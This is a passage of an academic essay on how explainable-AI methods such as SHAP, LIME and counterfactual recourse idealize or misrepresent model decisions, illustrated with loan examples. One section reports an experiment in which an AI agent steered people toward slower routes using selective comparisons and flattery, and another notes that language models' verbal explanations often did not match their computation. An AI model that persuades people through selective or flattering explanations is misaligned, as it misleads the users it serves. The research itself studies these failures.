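Sullivan also cites research in which LIME and SHAP explanations hid the feature that mattered most to the decision. This is a direct failure of elimination, but the research shows only that it can happen and doesn't measure how often.

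### What a score of zero means

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) makes a stronger case against SHAP. Its theorem covers SHAP and any other method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and an average output. It is linear, roughly, if it scores features separately when they don't interact.

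If a model's approval score is just the applicant's income percentile, the median applicant scores 0.5, which is also the average over all applicants. Completeness then requires SHAP to give this applicant's income an attribution of zero, even though income is the only thing the model uses. Replacing this applicant's income with someone else's would almost always change the output.

Bilodeau and colleagues generalize this. Suppose a user wants to tell from a feature's score which of two things is true of the model near a particular applicant, for example whether raising income helps or hurts. Let Spec be the chance of correctly accepting the first hypothesis and Sens the chance of correctly rejecting it, each in the worst case. Then

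$$\text{Spec} \leq 1 - \text{Sens}$$

A coin flip achieves 0.5 for both, so the user can't count on doing better than guessing. The proof keeps the model fixed near the applicant and changes it far away, which shifts the average and can produce any score.

The theorem applies only to fairly flexible classes of models, which include neural networks of moderate size but not linear models. It is also a worst-case result, so Bilodeau and colleagues checked it on eight datasets, training ten networks on each. SHAP was close to guessing in almost every test. LIME and simple gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

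*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) objects that simple scores can be expected to fail on very nonlinear models, and proves that scoring features one at a time can fail even for extremely simple functions if some of the features correlate. It also shows that scoring groups of features can work. In the lender example, late payments and postcode would share one score, which fits a rule that uses them only as a pair.

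These theorems mostly concern small changes near a case, while elimination removes features altogether, so they don't prove that SHAP fails elimination in general. But they show that nobody should assume a feature is irrelevant just because its SHAP value is zero. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly, as elimination does. In one of their examples, with ten features, about 20,000 queries would detect more than 90% of the cases in which a small change matters, without false alarms.

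### Tests that already came close to elimination

Sullivan wrote in 2024 that she knew of no experimental test that captures elimination. This is fair if she meant a standard test that removes every combination of the features LIME or SHAP marks as unimportant, but several lines of work had come close to such a test.

One test is the deletion test, such as pixel flipping, in which researchers alter an image's pixels in order of their importance scores and watch how the prediction changes. They usually start with the highest scores, which checks that the named features matter. Starting with the lowest would be close to elimination, but it follows one sequence instead of trying every combination.

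*Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation* describes another test, a pair of requirements proposed for neural networks. If the network doesn't depend on a feature, the explanation must give that feature a score of zero. If an input differs from the baseline in only one feature and gets a different prediction, the explanation must give that feature a nonzero score. The second requirement is the special case of elimination where there is only one feature to remove.

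Logic-based methods come closest to providing this test. An abductive explanation is a set of feature values that guarantees the model's output whatever the other features are, and no value can be dropped without losing the guarantee. This is the strict version of elimination in the last column of the table, with the test for simplicity built in. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) applies the approach to models made of if-then rules, and cites earlier work by Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva on validating and repairing explanations from less rigorous methods. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) replaces the guarantee with a probability, much as prob does. The inventors of LIME had also developed if-then explanations, which must hold for a high enough share of the inputs that satisfy the rule.

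Sullivan mentions a proposal that explanations should give sufficient conditions for a decision, but sets it aside as a norm for explanations, not idealizations. The distinction doesn't help much here, because a set of features is sufficient for a decision exactly when changing the other features can't alter the decision, which is what elimination checks.

Other researchers have studied the reverse error, a high score for a feature that doesn't matter. Bilodeau and colleagues cite two papers showing that one version of SHAP can give a large score to a feature the model never uses. Such an explanation could pass elimination, since its error is to include too much, but it would fail a test for simplicity. *Explainable AI needs formalization*, from 2026, reports that LIME, SHAP and pixel flipping all assign importance to variables with no statistical connection to the outcome. Whether this is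 a mistake depends on the explanation's purpose. A model may use such a variable to cancel noise in another one, which an engineer debugging the model would want to know, but a doctor looking for signs of disease would be misled.

The computation required is an obstacle to all of these tests. If an explanation dismisses 20 features, there are over a million combinations of them to check. Removing all 20 at once isn't a reliable substitute, because the effects of two removals can cancel each other out. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, cites proofs that finding explanations that are both readable and exactly faithful is intractable for most models of interest, but argues that approximations can still be legitimate if researchers validate them. For elimination, this suggests testing a random sample of combinations and reporting the share that pass.

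### Random networks and language models

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a different check, which is to run the same method on the trained network and on randomized copies of it, and accept a finding only if it clearly exceeds what the copies produce. Twenty copies are enough for the usual 5% standard of statistical significance. The title refers to neuroscientists who put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "active" brain regions with the standard analysis of the time. Schuster and Boge raised the equivalent problem in AI, that some methods give plausible results even for random networks.

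This control complements elimination but can't replace it. A random network still computes something, and an explanation could describe that computation correctly. But if a method highlights the same pixels whatever the network's settings are, it is probably describing the image rather than the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also discusses the problem of applicant (1,1,1), where several mechanisms are each sufficient for the output. It recommends reporting all the explanations that fit equally well. The lender would then tell the applicant about the debt, the late payments and the postcode.

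Sullivan's paper doesn't deal with large language models, so applying her rules to them extends her work. Map would have to compare probabilities over possible next words and allow some error. Elimination is closer to existing practice. Researchers who think they have found the circuit, or small part of a network, that performs some task often switch off everything outside it and check that the output stays about the same. But when they switch off one part, another may take over, so a part that normally performs the task can look irrelevant. Removing parts in every combination would catch some of these cases, but it would take even more computation than for a loan model.

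It is also unclear what the list of parts should contain. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that researchers use "feature" both for a component inside the model and for the property of the text that the component represents. They doubt there is one correct way to divide a network into parts. For a loan model, the evaluator can at least take the list from the input form.

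Language models can also explain their answers in words, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites several studies in which these explanations did not match the computation. An evaluator could apply a rough form of elimination by deleting a detail of the prompt that the explanation doesn't mention. If the answer changes, the explanation probably left out a difference-maker. If the answer stays the same, the detail may still have played a part, because another factor might have been enough by itself to produce that answer.

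## Counterfactual explanations and what users are told

LIME and SHAP can misdescribe a model. Counterfactual explanations seem safer because a program finds them by changing the applicant's data and running the black box again. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, call them "always truthful" to the model for this reason, and complain that explanations built on simpler stand-in models "lie" about the original.

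Sullivan replies that a method still has to choose which of many true counterfactuals to show, and that the choice depends on assumptions about which differences matter. The method that Mothilal and colleagues propose makes several. It looks for a set of $k$ altered applications $c_1, \dots, c_k$ that minimizes

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{yloss}(f(c_i), y) + \frac{\lambda_1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(c_i, x) - \lambda_2\,\text{diversity}(c_1, \dots, c_k)$$

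The yloss term penalizes altered applications that don't get the desired decision $y$ from the model $f$. The distance term penalizes those far from the real application $x$, and the diversity term rewards sets whose members differ from one another. Someone has to set $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ and define distance. By default, the method counts every change of category as 1, so it treats earning a degree as no harder than changing any other category. Mothilal and colleagues know that degrees are hard to get, and they let users set their own weights, but the default is a deliberate distortion that affects what the applicant reads.

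The lender with three flags rejects applicant (0,1,1), who has late payments and a high-risk postcode. Removing either flag would reverse the rejection. Both counterfactuals are true, but an applicant who sees only the one about late payments won't learn that their address counted against them.

### Understanding, contesting and reversing a decision

Wachter and colleagues gave counterfactuals three purposes: helping people understand a decision, contest it, or reverse it. Applicant (0,1,1) needs different information for each. Paying on time is the practical way to reverse the decision. The postcode might be grounds for contesting it, especially if postcodes stand in for race. To understand the decision, the applicant needs both facts, because the model rejects people for the combination.

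The conflict is worse when a feature that nobody can change made the biggest difference. Suppose a model approves scores of 50 or more, adds a point for every £1,000 of savings, and subtracts 30 points if the applicant is a woman. A woman who scores 45 is told that another £5,000 in savings would get her the loan. This is true, and she may be able to save that much. But a man with the same finances would have scored 75, so the advice leaves out the main reason for her rejection.

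Sullivan and Verreault-Julien (2022), in *From Explanation to Recommendation*, point out that recourse methods can mask bias because they discard counterfactuals about unchangeable features. For example, "If you were younger, the loan would have been approved" explains something about the model but is useless as advice. Some features, such as a credit score, do change, but only as a result of something else the person does.

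Sullivan and Verreault-Julien therefore want to treat recourse as a recommendation, more like a shopping site's suggestions than an explanation. The designer first works out which few of the many possible actions would help a person, then decides how to present them. They judge the recommendations by what people have a real opportunity to do, following the capability approach associated with the economist Amartya Sen. For instance, one of two applicants with equal incomes may find it much harder to save £5,000 because they care for a relative. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien suggest offering options that require different amounts of time and resources, though too many options could overwhelm people.

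SIDEs builds on this proposal. Sullivan allows recourse advice to leave out or distort the main reason for a decision, as long as users know that it is advice and not an account of why the model made that decision. This condition resolves the conflict between recourse and understanding, but it does little for someone who wants to contest the decision. The woman in the example could read a correctly labeled recommendation and never learn that she has grounds for complaint.

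Huang and Grote (2026) take up that problem in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*. They call a decision contestable if the person has information showing a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review. They argue that the counterfactuals useful for contesting a decision tend to concern features such as race and gender, which recourse leaves out, so no single counterfactual can be expected to serve both recourse and contestation. Checking one feature at a time isn't enough either, because a job applicant might have got an interview as a white man even though changing only race or only gender would have made no difference. With $n$ suspect yes-or-no features, there are $2^n - 1$ combinations to check.

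An institution may also avoid showing counterfactuals that would embarrass it. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, warn that recourse invites this kind of selective explanation, and argue that explanations should aim at understanding instead. Huang and Grote object that the main reason for a decision may not be the one a person needs. If a rejected applicant would have been accepted had their race been different, that is enough to contest the decision, even if race was a minor factor overall. They propose letting people ask the model a limited number of their own what-if questions. This would work well for the lender with three flags, which has only seven other combinations to try, but with dozens of features, people would need some idea of what to ask.

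### Why recourse needs a causal model

Even when people can change every relevant feature, a good explanation may be bad advice. "Debt" passed the elimination test for applicant (1,1,1), but clearing the debt wouldn't get this person the loan. Advice on recourse has to include changes that are enough for approval. A counterfactual method would avoid this mistake because it would run (0,1,1) through the model before recommending anything.

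It would not catch the mistake for applicant (1,0,1), who has debt and a high-risk postcode but no late payments. Without the debt she becomes (0,0,1), and the model approves her. But suppose she has been using a credit card to pay her bills. Once she clears the card and stops using it, she misses some bills and becomes (0,1,1), and the model rejects her. The counterfactual was true of the model, but the advice failed because removing her debt also led to late payments.

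A structural causal model represents such effects. It has an equation for each feature, which gives the feature's value in terms of its causes and of background factors that nobody has recorded. For late payments ($L$) and debt ($D$), the equation might be

$$L := (1 - D)(1 - S)$$

where $S$ is 1 if the person's income covers the bills without borrowing, and 0 if not. People miss payments only when they have neither credit nor enough income. Predicting what happens if the applicant clears her debt takes three steps:

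1. Infer the background factor $S$ from what the lender knows about her.
2. Set $D$ to 0 and leave the other equations alone.
3. Calculate the remaining features, which gives $L = 1 - S$.

So she gets the loan if $S = 1$ and is rejected again if $S = 0$. But the lender can't complete step 1. While she has the debt, $L$ is 0 whatever $S$ is, so her record looks the same in both cases.

Sullivan says that an explanation meant for understanding can ignore causal connections between features, especially if the black box ignores them too. An explanation meant for recourse can't, because its ideals are feasibility and actionability, which depend on what happens outside the model (the model-world question). It needs a structural causal model, though perhaps an idealized one. She reports that most recourse methods don't aim for one, and she counts that as idealization failure.

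The standard is very demanding. In *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) prove that nobody can in general guarantee recourse without knowing the true equations, unless the features that the person changes affect no other features. More data and randomized experiments don't help, because two sets of equations can predict the same results for every experiment and still imply different outcomes for what would have happened to a particular person.

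They offer two ways to manage without a guarantee. One averages over many possible equations, assuming that the background factors add random noise of a standard kind. It then recommends the cheapest action for which

$$\mathbb{E}[h] \;\geq\; 0.5 + \gamma\sqrt{\text{Var}[h]}$$

where $h$ is the model's score after the action, 0.5 is the cutoff for approval, and $\gamma$ sets how cautious to be. Suppose 70% of people with the record of applicant (1,0,1) could pay their bills without borrowing, and count approval as 1 and rejection as 0. The average is then 0.7 and the standard deviation about 0.46. With $\gamma = 0$, clearing the debt qualifies as a recommendation. With $\gamma = 1$ the average would have to reach 0.96, so the lender would need to recommend something safer, such as clearing the debt only after building up enough savings to cover the bills.

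The other method makes no assumption about the form of the equations and estimates the average effect of an action on similar people. Sullivan regards the probabilistic approach as a possible success because it applies a version of her prob rule to causal models. Whether it succeeds for applicants probably depends on what they are told. A 70% chance may be worth taking, but applicants who are told only "clear your debt" don't learn that the action is expected to fail three times in ten.

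### Recourse research in 2025 and 2026

Both methods from 2020 require knowing which features affect which, but not the equations. Li, Sinnott and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity*, drop this requirement because several causal diagrams usually fit the same data. In their example, a mortgage lender can't tell whether savings reduce debt or debt prevents saving. The easiest action under each assumption fails under the other, but a slightly harder one that sets both savings and debt works under both.

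Requiring an action to work under every diagram leaves many people with no recommendation. Li and colleagues tested a looser rule, under which the action has to work for only a certain share of the diagrams. In a simulation with 20 features and 1,000 rejected people, the number who received a recommendation rose from 341 to 436, but the number whose recommendation worked fell from 251 to 184. The success rate dropped from 74% to 42%. Even under the stricter rule, about a quarter of the recommendations failed, although the researchers had supplied the correct set of diagrams, which real lenders would have to estimate.

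*Your Recourse, My Loss?* (2025) questions the focus on one applicant at a time. It considers what happens when capacity is limited, so that people following recommendations compete with each other. If a bank can fund only 100 more loans and tells 1,000 people to save £5,000, most of them could follow the advice and still be refused, which a causal model of one person's finances wouldn't show.

Researchers have also tested whether the usual measures of a good counterfactual match what people want. For *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), 43 people took part in two interview sessions. They first compared pairs of counterfactuals, which let the researchers estimate how much weight each person gave each feature. These weights predicted people's preferred counterfactuals with 84% accuracy, a 34% improvement over measures such as closeness to the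 original application. This is good evidence against using a single measure of distance for everyone. But people may prefer a change they can't make, which is why Sullivan and Verreault-Julien would judge recommendations by people's real opportunities rather than their preferences.

### The user-facing phase

The wording of an explanation can easily make it sound like advice. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) carefully separates the question of why a bank rejected a loan from the question of how to get approved. But most people would probably read its sample answer to the first question as advice: the loan would have been approved if the applicant's income had been $10,000 higher.

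The last phase of SIDEs deals with this problem. Sullivan asks whether users understand the purpose of an explanation, how it can convey that it is an idealization, and whether researchers evaluate it for that purpose or for another.

Sullivan finds that researchers often test recourse for the wrong purpose, by asking whether it helps people understand the model's boundary between approval and rejection. She cites Mothilal and colleagues as one example, but their test is even further from what an applicant needs than she suggests. To compare their counterfactuals with LIME, they trained a very simple program on each set of examples and checked how well it predicted the model's decisions on nearby inputs. The program stood in for a person who extrapolates rationally from the examples, so the test involved no people and could not show whether anyone was able to follow the advice.

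Sullivan doesn't give a template for telling users that an explanation is an idealization, but the lender could write to applicant (1,0,1): "Clearing your debt would probably get you approved next time. This advice assumes that you keep paying your bills on time and that we don't change our model. It does not give all our reasons." To test the notice, the lender could ask applicants whether it told them why they were rejected and what could make the advice fail. An applicant who answers that debt was the whole reason has misunderstood the notice, even if they found the wording clear.

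Recent user studies rarely ask such questions. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, interviewed ten people about how they spot fake reviews, then had a language model write explanations using the same kinds of clues. They asked 166 people to compare these with a standard method that highlights important words. The written explanations were rated higher for understandability, satisfaction, trust, persuasiveness and help with decisions. These ratings measure how the explanations came across, and an explanation with persuasive, familiar reasoning could score well while misrepresenting the classifier. Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, had already warned against designing explanations to match people's intuitions, because explanations should help people decide whether to trust a model rather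 than persuade them to trust it.

An experiment by Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explainable AI*, shows why persuasiveness is a poor goal. They asked 50 people to choose a driving route from a map marked with travel times. An AI agent then recommended a route, typically a longer one, and the participants chose again. Forty-four changed their minds at least once. An agent that compared its route only with even slower ones persuaded people more than 43% of the time, as did an agent that gave them many general remarks about traffic and distance. An agent that used formulas succeeded 15% of the time, and one that used flattery succeeded 18% of the time. When participants instead saw a table of routes ranked by speed, with a bad recommendation but no explicit explanation, the recommendation persuaded them 10.7% of the time.

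The stakes were low, and the table differed from the other conditions in several ways, so the study doesn't show exactly how much the explanations contributed. But the agent that compared routes is a good answer to the claim that counterfactuals are always truthful, because its comparisons could all be accurate and people still ended up on a slower road because of the comparisons it left out.

### Measuring what an explanation adds

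Sullivan's phase calls for tests that fit the purpose, and Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, provide a way to construct them. The evaluator describes a decision, the possible states of the world, and a score for each combination. In their medical example, a doctor decides whether to do a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and skipping it scores 0.5. The evaluator then calculates three quantities:

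- The theoretic value is the most that anyone could gain by using all the information about each case, compared with knowing only how common each state is. For the biopsy it was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the score without that information.
- The human-complementary value is the part of this gain that people don't already achieve by themselves.
- The behavioral value is how much people's decisions actually improve when they see the explanation.

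An ideal reasoner who had the case data and the model's prediction would gain nothing from an explanation, because a program computed the explanation from that information alone. Explanations can help people only because people don't use all the information they have.

Guo and colleagues applied this to two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Highlighting words with LIME raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 13), but highlighting random words raised it by 7 (3 to 10), so much of the benefit may not have depended on which words LIME chose. In the other, people judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive, and explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. Most of those explanations added little to what people could already tell from the text, so a small trial without explanations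 could have predicted the result. They also cite an analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, in which explanations did not significantly improve decisions overall.

The method would suit recourse well. A lender could give the recommendation to a random half of rejected applicants, then compare how many in each half are later approved and what it cost them. This would measure whether the advice is useful, which is the purpose of recourse. It wouldn't measure whether applicants understand the advice's limits or whether the advice tells them anything true about the model, and the random highlighting shows that an explanation can improve decisions without doing the latter. SIDEs requires both, so the lender would still have to ask applicants what they took the advice to mean.

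### Which failures are deceptive

Sullivan contrasts successful idealizations with "deceptive" explanations, in which idealization fails, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. Other researchers classify misleading explanations differently. Tekkesinoglu (2026), in *When Explanations Deceive*, separates unintentional deception, caused by a method's limits or by human biases, from intentional deception through fabrication, concealment or manipulation. Between them is a grey area in which people know about a method's limits but ignore or exploit them. Ehsan and Riedl (2021), in *Explainability pitfalls*, call unintended harm a pitfall rather than deception. *Why Do Explanations Fail?* (2024) sorts failures by whether they come from the system or the user.

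Sullivan's broad use of "deceptive" has some merit. An applicant who pays off a debt because of a misleading explanation, and still doesn't get the loan, is no better off even if the lender meant well. An evaluator can also test an explanation much more easily than someone's motives. But under SIDEs an explanation can fail for many reasons, including that a practice lacks justification or a method falls short of perfect fidelity. If an engineer knows that a surrogate matches the black box 85% of the time, and uses it only to decide where to look for bugs, the surrogate is a failed idealization by the map rule, but it hasn't deceived anyone.

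It would be clearer to call an explanation deceptive only if it gives users a false belief about the model, the decision or their options, and to treat intent as a separate question about blame. By this standard, "clear your debt" misleads applicant (1,0,1) if she takes it as a promise, though the lender may have made an honest mistake. Telling applicant (0,1,1) only about late payments is deceptive if it leaves them thinking their postcode played no part, even though the statement is true and passes every accuracy test. If the lender chose it to hide the postcode, the deception is also intentional. A lender that has read the research on SHAP's limits and keeps sending out SHAP scores without a warning belongs in Tekkesinoglu's grey area. As the research accumulates, that becomes harder to call an innocent mistake.
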